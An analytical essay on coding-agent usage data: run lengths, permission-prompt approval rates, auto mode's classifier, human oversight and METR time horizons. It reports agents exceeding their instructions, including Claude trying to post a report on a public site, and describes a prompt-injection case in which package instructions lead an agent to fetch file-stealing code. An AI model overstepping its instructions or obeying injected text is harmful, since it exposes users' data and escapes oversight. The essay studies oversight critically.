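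The SWE-chat logs, which developers chose to share, have the shortest typical runs of the three. Half of the Claude Code runs that Baumann and colleagues measured lasted about 20 seconds or less. This is surprising because their method doesn't end a run when the agent asks a question, which should make their runs longer than Anthropic's. Part of the reason may be messages that a program inserted under the user's name, since each one mistaken for a real prompt splits a run in two.

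The median run length stayed fairly stable from January to September, while the 99.9th percentile fluctuated. Some fluctuation is inevitable at this sample size. If Claude Code's share of prompts matches its share of sessions, the logs contain about 158,000 Claude Code runs, or roughly 4,500 a week. The weekly 99.9th percentile would then depend on the four or five longest runs, so one developer with a slow test suite could move it.

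In the April version of their paper, Baumann and colleagues reported that the 99.9th percentile had passed 100 minutes and described "a clear upward trend". By September, with three times as many sessions, they no longer found one. The September figure of 55 minutes pools the whole period, so it is not directly comparable with the April figure, which was a peak near the end of the period that version covered. But the 90th percentile, which rests on far more runs, also fell, from just "below seven minutes" to under a minute and a half. A change that large probably comes from the projects that joined the dataset, or from how the researchers divided the logs into runs, rather than from developers suddenly setting much smaller tasks.

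Baumann and colleagues also report average run lengths of 6.3 minutes for prompts about writing code and 3.5 minutes for prompts about understanding or testing it. These averages do not fit the percentiles. If half of all runs last at most 20 seconds and another 40% last at most 90 seconds, then together they add no more than this to the mean:

0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 90 = 46 seconds

For the mean to reach 6.3 minutes, the remaining tenth of runs would have to average about 55 minutes, but only one run in a thousand is longer than that. Even for a mean of 3.5 minutes, that tenth would have to average 27 minutes.

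The averages leave out prompts about debugging and version control and a large "other" category, which together made up 53% of prompts in the April release. Many of these, such as a request to commit the latest changes, take seconds. The averages may also include agents other than Claude Code, and a few runs left hanging for days can raise a mean without affecting the percentiles. The published numbers are not enough to work out how much each of these affects the averages, so the percentiles are the safer figures to quote for Claude Code.

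Jellyfish Research's median of one minute is the lowest value its formula can produce, so it is consistent with both 45 and 20 seconds. (One of its captions describes the figures in the table as session durations, but they match the run durations in the rest of the article.) Its 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes is probably higher than the others partly because it includes idle gaps and may include scripted runs. In the longest runs, agents building user interfaces or data pipelines spent much of their time waiting for tests or data jobs. Agents working on logins and access rights waited the least.

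In data from Jellyfish Research, which sells productivity analytics, the longest agent runs produced no more commits (saved sets of code changes) per minute than the short ones, though Jellyfish describes long-running agents as more productive. The longest 0.1% of runs averaged 0.404 commits, about 20 times the 0.020 average for the shortest 90%. But they lasted at least 94 minutes, while the percentiles imply that the shortest 90% averaged at most about four minutes, which makes the longest runs at least 23 times as long.

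### What "9x longer" measures

On 7 August 2026, a week before it began making auto mode the default, Anthropic wrote that in auto mode Claude "works 9x longer between interruptions than under the previous default". The comparison covers all Claude Code usage. Anthropic gave no durations and did not define "interruption". It attributed the difference to sessions pausing less often, which suggests that permission prompts count as interruptions.

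If it does, the figure could be accurate without any run getting longer. Suppose an agent does nine minutes of work in Manual mode and stops for eight evenly spaced permission prompts, so it works for one minute at a time. In auto mode it does the same nine minutes without a pause, so it works nine times longer between interruptions. In both modes, the run begins with one human message, contains nine minutes of work, and ends when the agent finishes. In the auth.ts example, removing the three prompts would make the uninterrupted stretches four times longer on average.

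It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the 45-second median by nine and conclude that typical runs last almost seven minutes. The SWE-chat median also stayed stable into September, after the default had changed for many users, but this is only weak evidence because some SWE-chat developers had probably turned off permission prompts long before.

"Interruption" could instead mean a person stopping the agent, such as by pressing Esc. But most runs end because the agent finishes, so those runs would not get longer if people stopped the agent less often.

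The comparison has a selection problem under either definition. When Anthropic published the figure, everyone using auto mode had chosen it or worked for an employer that had. These users may have been setting larger tasks anyway, so the mode may not account for all of the ninefold difference.

Auto mode may lengthen some runs, since it discourages the agent from stopping to ask questions. When Anthropic announced the new default, it wrote that auto mode lets Claude work autonomously for longer stretches, but it gave no run durations. The median and 99.9th percentile run lengths for the same users before and after they switched to auto mode would be much more informative.

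### Overnight, scheduled and cloud runs

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Anthropic about starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Zhou's team gives these agents a measurable goal, such as a better score on tests of the driving software, so they can check their own progress without a person.

This run lasted seven hours, about nine times as long as Anthropic's 99.9th percentile at its peak. If Zhou started it in an ordinary interactive session, it belongs in the same kind of data as other runs, but it would hardly affect the published figures. The 99.9th percentile is only the lower bound of the longest thousandth of runs, so those runs could all grow from one hour to seven without changing it. To show whether overnight runs are becoming common, a company would have to publish the number of runs longer than, say, four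 hours, or their share of all agent time.

Anthropic published Zhou's account to promote auto mode, so it is evidence that such runs happen, but not that they are common. In the same article, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, describes working in twenty-minute bursts. He switched to auto mode for safety and didn't particularly want longer runs.

The model may also be active for only a small part of a long agent run. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, or about 3.8 hours. Another agent sorted the night into categories such as model time, tests, builds and idle time between messages, and estimated that about 10% of the time would be miscategorized. After a few changes to the process, the next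 run produced twice as many features.

That same night, Blahunka had one agent act as a manager, which approved each plan, started a new agent for each feature and merged the finished work. The whole night could be a single run if measured from one human message to the next. An analyst who mistook the manager's instructions for human messages would instead count many much shorter runs.

Anthropic's February durations cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude scheduled and scripted jobs. Gusto, for example, has unattended jobs that compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and the project tracker Jira. If a timer or script starts these jobs, the February durations would not include them, however long they ran.

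The three sets of Claude Code figures also exclude cloud agents that run in other companies' products. Noqta's *Cursor Launches Cloud Agents That Code Autonomously for Days* reports that Cursor's long-running agents can work for 25 to more than 52 hours. These runs demonstrate what the product can do and don't indicate how long its users' agents normally run. Noqta also reports that cloud agents create over 30% of the pull requests that Cursor itself merges.

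Cursor also records each user's longest-running agent. In *The record for the longest-running agent on cursor.com/profile has not been updated*, a bug report from August 2026, a user complained that a run of about 8.4 hours was missing. This record is even less representative than a 99.9th percentile, because a single stuck agent can set it and short runs never lower it.

A longer run does not necessarily produce a better result. One contributor to *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*, a thread on Cursor's forum, gave the same small request to a long-running Cursor agent with a three-hour limit and to Claude Code. The Cursor agent took much longer and produced work of about the same quality. This is only one person's trial, but it suggests that an agent may run for a long time because it is slow rather than because it is capable.

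### Agent-hours and parallel runs

OpenAI has published usage figures for Codex that give the total of all a person's runs in a day rather than the length of each run. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June 2026 had it running for 2.5 hours in total. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports more than 60 hours for the same group, spread over several agents working at once.

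Daily totals of agent hours don't show how long an agent works between human messages. Seventy-one hours in one day could be three runs of nearly 24 hours each, or 1,420 runs of three minutes each. The median employee's 2.5 hours could be 200 runs of 45 seconds each.

Johnston and colleagues also count time differently from the Claude Code studies. They include gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses and remove longer ones, which usually mean the agent is paused or waiting for the user. This excludes most lunch breaks, but it also excludes time an agent spends waiting for a single 40-minute test. They leave out batch scripts and assign an overnight run entirely to the day it began.

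Between 7 April and June, the daily total at the 99th percentile grew by nearly 88% within OpenAI. Outside the company, it grew by about 50% for personal account users and 25% for business account users. This growth could have come from longer runs or from people starting more agents at the same time.

Most Codex users outside OpenAI still did not run agents in parallel. In the week before 11 June, 63.9% of personal users and 67.4% of business users never had two runs in different conversations overlap for at least 30 seconds. Only 10.7% of OpenAI staff had no such overlap, and 28.6% had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week.

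Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives a very different figure from OpenAI for about the same time: more than 60% of users ran several Codex tasks at once at some point during the day. The weekly share should be higher than this daily one, because a week offers more chances for tasks to overlap, but it is lower. The Axios figure may cover a different group of users or include tasks that are open but not active. Johnston and colleagues state their definition, so their figure is the better one to use.

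Cursor reports a similar divide between heavy and ordinary users. Among the most engaged tenth of its users, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The comparison may be partly circular, because if Cursor measures engagement by the amount of agent use, running several agents at once helps put a user in the top tenth.

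Hours can also refer to the size of a task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Neither OpenAI nor Cursor appears to have published a median or 99.9th percentile for the length of single runs. The code editor Zed collects data that could help fill this gap, because people can use different agents in it. According to Zed's *Agent Metrics*, the company records which agent a person used and how long the agent took to respond, and excludes its own staff and experimental versions of the editor. Measuring response times in the same way for every agent would avoid many of the differences in definition that make the present figures hard to compare.

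## Whether people still supervise once prompts are off

A permission prompt improves safety only if the person answering it would refuse a dangerous command. Anthropic's data suggest that people rarely do, so turning the prompts off may reduce safety less than it seems to. It is harder to tell whether people then supervise in other ways, such as watching the agent and stopping it, or checking its work afterwards.

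### What the approval rates show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Refusals appear to have fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%, but Anthropic did not say what period or which users either figure covers. Auto mode was also released between the two reports, and users who switched to it stopped answering most prompts, so the August figure describes a different group.

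Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But the rate could be just as high if users read every prompt and nearly every command was harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user who refuses it and 29 merely unhelpful ones has a 97% approval rate, and so does a careless user who approves it and refuses 30 harmless ones.

Automatic reviewers, which don't get tired, approve requests about as often as people do. In OpenAI's published sample, the Codex reviewer allowed 99% of requests. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, so it allows about 96%. The mix of actions differs between products, but a 97% approval rate is unremarkable compared with these figures.

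Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single commands. Anthropic offers this as evidence that users scrutinise some dialogs more than others, and the gap is too large to dismiss. But users often reject a plan as an ordinary part of working on it, for example to add a feature, even if nothing in it is wrong or risky.

In Anthropic's June study, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions, which also helps to explain the gap. A programmer knows whether a plan matches what they want. Judging a long shell command takes more effort, and the command usually involves a choice they had already left to the agent. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but it is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous step in one.

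### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how people respond to dangerous permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

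Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two reviewers caught. The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

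Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This is the best available evidence for approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, the late group may include more people who click quickly.

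Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Perhaps they didn't read the commands, didn't understand them, or saw no reason to care about a codebase that wasn't theirs.

That last possibility is the most serious limit on the experiment. A tester loses nothing by approving the deletion of a stranger's practice database, and may reasonably assume that the environment is disposable. Programmers working on their own company's systems have more reason to read the prompt and know better what would be dangerous there, but the experiment can't show how much better they would do. Even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss nearly half.

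The test may also have been unusually easy for auto mode. The classifier judges whether the user authorised an action, and presumably nothing in the user's messages supports a command planted by a research vendor. Anthropic's engineers found in March that the classifier's typical mistake is to recognise that an action is dangerous but accept a vague request as permission for it, such as treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

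The March classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. A person therefore probably stopped at least some of the actions, which shows that human review can work when the reviewer knows the project.

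A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocks everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic's August announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. In the March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 calls from Anthropic's staff, so it probably did not reach its 89% catch rate by blocking indiscriminately.

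Anthropic designed the experiment and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The commands it chose, or its definition of "clearly dangerous", could have favoured the classifier. A replication with programmers working in their own projects and commands chosen by someone else would be much more useful than a larger version of the same study. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still wide enough that auto mode would probably do better than the average person clicking through prompts, though it might not do better than a careful one.

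### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the ten-point severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

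Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. In an invented example, people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 sessions in each contain serious harm. The safety systems flag all 48 of these plus some harmless ones, for a total of 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm then appears in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, although the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode could have more harmless sessions flagged if, for example, an attempt that the classifier blocks is enough to get a session flagged. Publishing the number of flagged sessions and of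 all sessions in each mode would show whether this happened.

The users also differed, because auto mode was still opt-in. Those who used it may have worked on safer projects. Some may also have set larger tasks, which would give the agent more chances to do harm and make auto mode look worse than it is.

Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run without anyone seeing a prompt. Broad allow-rules work in Manual mode but not in auto mode, so part of the gap may come from old rules rather than careless approvals. That would still be a reason to prefer auto mode, but it would not show how well people review commands.

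### The commands a classifier lets through

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode had allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. His main worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. In March he had objected to AI-based defences because they are non-deterministic, so the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time.

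Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks like routine setup, but the program it fetches steals every file it can reach. He does not see how any version of auto mode could stop this. A person at a permission prompt would probably approve the command too, so the example is a reason not to rely on either kind of review. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

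Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classification, and said people should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves each action by hand.

How much the 11% matters depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. At the experiment's rates, 1,000 dangerous attempts would lead to 110 harmful actions in auto mode and 864 with the testers reviewing. Attempts would have to become nearly eight times as common before auto mode let through more than the testers did. A careful reviewer who catches 80% would let through 200, so a rise of about 80% in attempts would cancel auto mode's advantage. Longer runs and more parallel agents could plausibly produce a rise of that size.

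In adversarial tests, outside firms try to get harmful actions past the classifier. These tests have exposed weaknesses for Anthropic to fix, but because the attacks are staged, they don't show how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

### Interrupting the agent

People who turn prompts off can still watch the agent and stop it. In its February study, Anthropic found that users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of runs, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

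Experienced users auto-approve actions more often than beginners, and Anthropic concludes that they have changed how they supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens and rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the two averages could rise together even if the people who auto-approve are not the ones who interrupt. The share of auto-approved sessions goes from about 20% to 40% with experience. If that change alone explained the extra interruptions, people would have to interrupt 21% of runs in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others:

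0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

A 21-fold difference seems too large. Experienced users probably interrupt more often in Manual mode as well, perhaps because they take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Dropout could affect this curve as well as the auto-approval curve. Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without prompts would test Anthropic's explanation much more directly.

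A rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that people stop the agent more often overall, because refusing a prompt can also stop it. If users refuse 3% of prompts, a run with three prompts has an 8.7% chance of at least one refusal. Someone who turns prompts off can no longer refuse them, so they could interrupt an extra 4% of runs and still step in less often than before, unless Anthropic already counts refusals as interruptions.

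Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% users wanted to do the next step themselves. If the mix is the same for experienced users, they interrupt only about 3% of runs to correct the agent or give it context.

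The Decoder notes that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of cases. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the typical run lasts under a minute and may need no correction. But because interventions are rare, they reveal little about what people are doing during the other runs.

In the public SWE-chat logs, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to the rate Anthropic reported for beginners. In one log, a user asked for a change to a README file. The agent started running installation commands, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

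Some of the interruptions in SWE-chat may be answers to a request for approval. The tool call that Claude Code uses to present a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all calls but is the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in just as planning turns into execution. Their totals imply that interruptions followed roughly 35% to 51% of the 2,966 plans, depending on how many of the interruptions came from Claude Code. Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans falls within that range. The logging tool may be recording rejected plans as interruptions. If so, about one in seven interruptions is an approval decision rather than a sign that someone was monitoring the agent.

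### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also bring a person back into the task by asking a question. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It also asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, reports the rates on the most complex tasks as 16.4% of turns for clarification and 7.1% for interruptions.

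In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code asks for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found the opposite, and Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Interruptions | 5% of runs for beginners, about 9% for experienced users | 4.5% of turns |
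| Clarification stops | More common than interruptions on complex tasks | About 3% of turns |
| How the researchers identify a clarification stop | Claude interprets why the agent stopped | The agent uses a special question tool |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the last row. Baumann and colleagues count uses of Claude Code's question tool, which shows the user a question with a set of possible answers. They therefore miss questions that the agent asks in ordinary text at the end of a reply, such as "Should I update the tests as well?" Anthropic's classification appears to include these, because Claude infers the reason for each stop from the surrounding session.

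Anthropic's category of clarification stops also covers several different reasons for stopping. Agents stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before taking an action. Another 21% were to get diagnostic information or test results, and 12% were to request missing passwords or access. In these last two groups, a third of the total, the agent may have been unable to continue without help, so it would be misleading to describe every clarification stop as an agent choosing to limit its own autonomy.

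The kind of task also matters. Anthropic's claim is about complex tasks, while the 3% covers all tasks, including requests to save the latest changes. Within SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns that began with a request to write code, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted to understand or test it. In both datasets, more demanding requests probably bring more questions. Some SWE-chat turns began with messages that a program inserted under the user's name, which may also lower the SWE-chat rates.

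The SWE-chat transcripts are public, so someone could count the questions agents write in ordinary text and check whether including them reverses the order. Until then, the claim that agents ask more often than people interrupt, or the opposite claim, is safe to quote only with the definition of what counts as asking.

More questions from Claude would not necessarily mean better supervision. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Safety depends on whether it asks before the few actions that the user would have refused, and neither dataset measures that.

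### Correcting the work afterwards

By far the most common form of supervision in SWE-chat is pushback after the agent has finished. Baumann and colleagues classify a prompt as pushback if the user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something doesn't work. Pushback followed about 46% of prompts. If interruptions are included, users objected to about half of all turns. The rates of interruptions, clarification stops and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September, a period that includes the first weeks of auto mode as the default.

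The 46% figure is approximate because a small language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human experts on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If the model mistook ordinary prompts for pushback about as often as it missed real pushback, the errors would largely cancel out. If all the errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The definition of pushback also includes users changing their minds about what they want, which is not a failure by the agent.

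Pushback is still good evidence that people look at the results. In sessions where the agent contributed code, users also deleted about 30% of its lines before saving the work to the project.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that only 9.33% of 16,118 problems were visibly resolved in the logs. Of those, 91.49% needed an explicit correction from the user, while the agent fixed 2.99% without one. However, the researchers identified problems by looking for user objections, so they mostly missed mistakes that the agent noticed and repaired quietly. This method made a high share of user corrections almost guaranteed.

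The same study found that 90.5% of the problems required extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust without damaging the system, and only 11 problems caused damage that was hard to reverse. The researchers warn against taking this as proof that agents are safe, because developers were catching mistakes before they spread. They doubt that such continuous review can keep up as people delegate longer tasks and leave agents working in the background.

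Correcting an agent afterwards works well when the mistake can be undone. In one incident at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it hadn't, an objection in the next message would have come too late, and someone watching the screen might not have pressed Esc in time.

### Human involvement outside Claude Code

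Anthropic estimated in February that a human was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests the share is lower for complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because these tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

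These shares are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but rarely missed it when it was there. A typical false positive is an agent that moderates user comments. People write the text it handles, but nobody is directing the agent.

Suppose Claude wrongly reports a human in 20% of the calls that have none. If h is the true share with a human involved, then:

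h + 0.2 × (1 − h) = 0.73

This gives h ≈ 66%. The same correction lowers the 87% to about 84% and the 67% to about 59%. The 20% error rate is invented, and the true rate may vary with complexity, so the correction shows only the direction of the bias.

The figures are upper bounds on the human involvement that Claude could identify in the records. Anthropic notes that customers may have people review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it, so true human oversight could be higher than the estimate in some systems. "Involved" is also a loose term. Someone who gave the instructions and then left may count the same as someone who approved every call.

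Jellyfish Research reports a much steeper decline in supervision with run length in Claude Code. It classifies supervision as low when the human is active for at most 30% of a turn. By that measure, supervision was low in 9% of the shortest 90% of turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of this difference is arithmetic, since one minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute turn. The measure also counts a person who silently reads along as inactive, so it can't show how attention changes as runs get longer.

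### Monitoring, or autonomy outpacing oversight

Anthropic and the SWE-chat researchers draw nearly opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. It therefore advises governments against requiring approval for every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its view, the important thing is whether people can notice problems and intervene.

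The experiment with the testers is the strongest evidence for this argument. If people approve most dangerous commands anyway, removing the prompts loses little protection and may free their attention for what they do examine, such as plans and finished code. Most software work also suits this approach because programmers can test the result and undo changes. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

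Baumann and colleagues conclude that "autonomy is outpacing oversight". Their best evidence is that people interrupted and corrected agents at about the same rate as before, even as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the saved code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. If people were watching more closely as agents wrote more of the code, we might expect interruptions or corrections to have risen. Code from sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of it introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. Different kinds of projects could account for part of that gap, and the scanner that found the weaknesses can raise false alarms.

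A flat rate could also mean that agents made fewer mistakes while people watched more closely. The logs can't show which explanation is right, because they record people's objections but not the mistakes nobody noticed. On balance, the data give much stronger support to the claim that people check finished work than to the claim that they monitor it in progress. That is reassuring for code that someone will test before release, but much less so for emails, payments and changes to live systems, where Anthropic's advice to review the actions in person makes sense.

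An employer could test monitoring directly by adapting Anthropic's experiment. With staff consent, it could show a harmless imitation of a dangerous action at random moments in real sessions and record how many people stop the agent and how quickly. Comparing sessions with and without prompts would show whether people who turn prompts off catch more of these actions, or miss more because they see less of what the agent does.

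## Comparing run length with the length of task agents can complete

In February 2026 Anthropic compared its longest Claude Code runs, which lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with an estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic had already concluded from its usage data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in use, which it called a "deployment overhang". The comparison seems to show how large the overhang is, since five hours is about seven times 42 minutes.

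Anthropic warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. The five hours are a person's working time, and the 42 minutes are an agent's. Converting both to the same kind of time removes between half and all of the gap for the longest runs. Typical runs still fall far short of what the models can do, but this could have several causes besides a lack of trust.

### How METR measures a time horizon

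A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate. METR's task suite for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks while being timed, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If nobody has completed a task while being timed, METR uses an expert's estimate. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), 29% of the tasks have such estimates.

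The agent then attempts every task alone, typically six or eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff check suspicious passes in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length:

p = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

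With h at 12 hours and β at 0.4, which is close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives these lengths:

| Chance of success | Length of task in human time |
| :--- | :--- |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 65 minutes |
| 90% | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |

The last two rows are only illustrative. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% but not 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks. Models also fail a few easy tasks for odd reasons, which flattens the fitted curve. In a research note from March 2026, METR tried other reasonable curves, and some doubled the 80% horizon. Still, the horizon shrinks very quickly as the required success rate rises.

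An even chance of completing a 12-hour task is an average across tasks, and an agent may reliably complete some and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent. An agent that fails a task will therefore often fail it again, but someone who learns which long tasks the agent handles well can delegate those with much better odds than 50%.

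### From five hours to a work week

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 tasks, corrected method | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h |

The two Opus 4.5 estimates come from METR's announcement of the larger suite, and the first is probably the source of Anthropic's "nearly 5 hours". Both predate 3 March 2026, when METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty on steep curves. The penalty had made the strongest models' 50% horizons too long, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest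 horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks considered that forecast much too conservative. But Cotra also advises against taking the 12 hours literally.

The upper end of that interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. Only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

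Even for horizons below 16 hours, a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a handful of tasks. Errors in the human completion times also tend to inflate the highest horizons, because the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length METR has overestimated. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

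Other corrections raise the estimates. METR ignores failed human attempts when calculating how long a task takes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for them lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The growth rate is therefore safer to quote than any one model's horizon, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate.

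On 20 November 2026, METR published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the 131 days METR found for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024. At that pace, growing from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes a little over six months.

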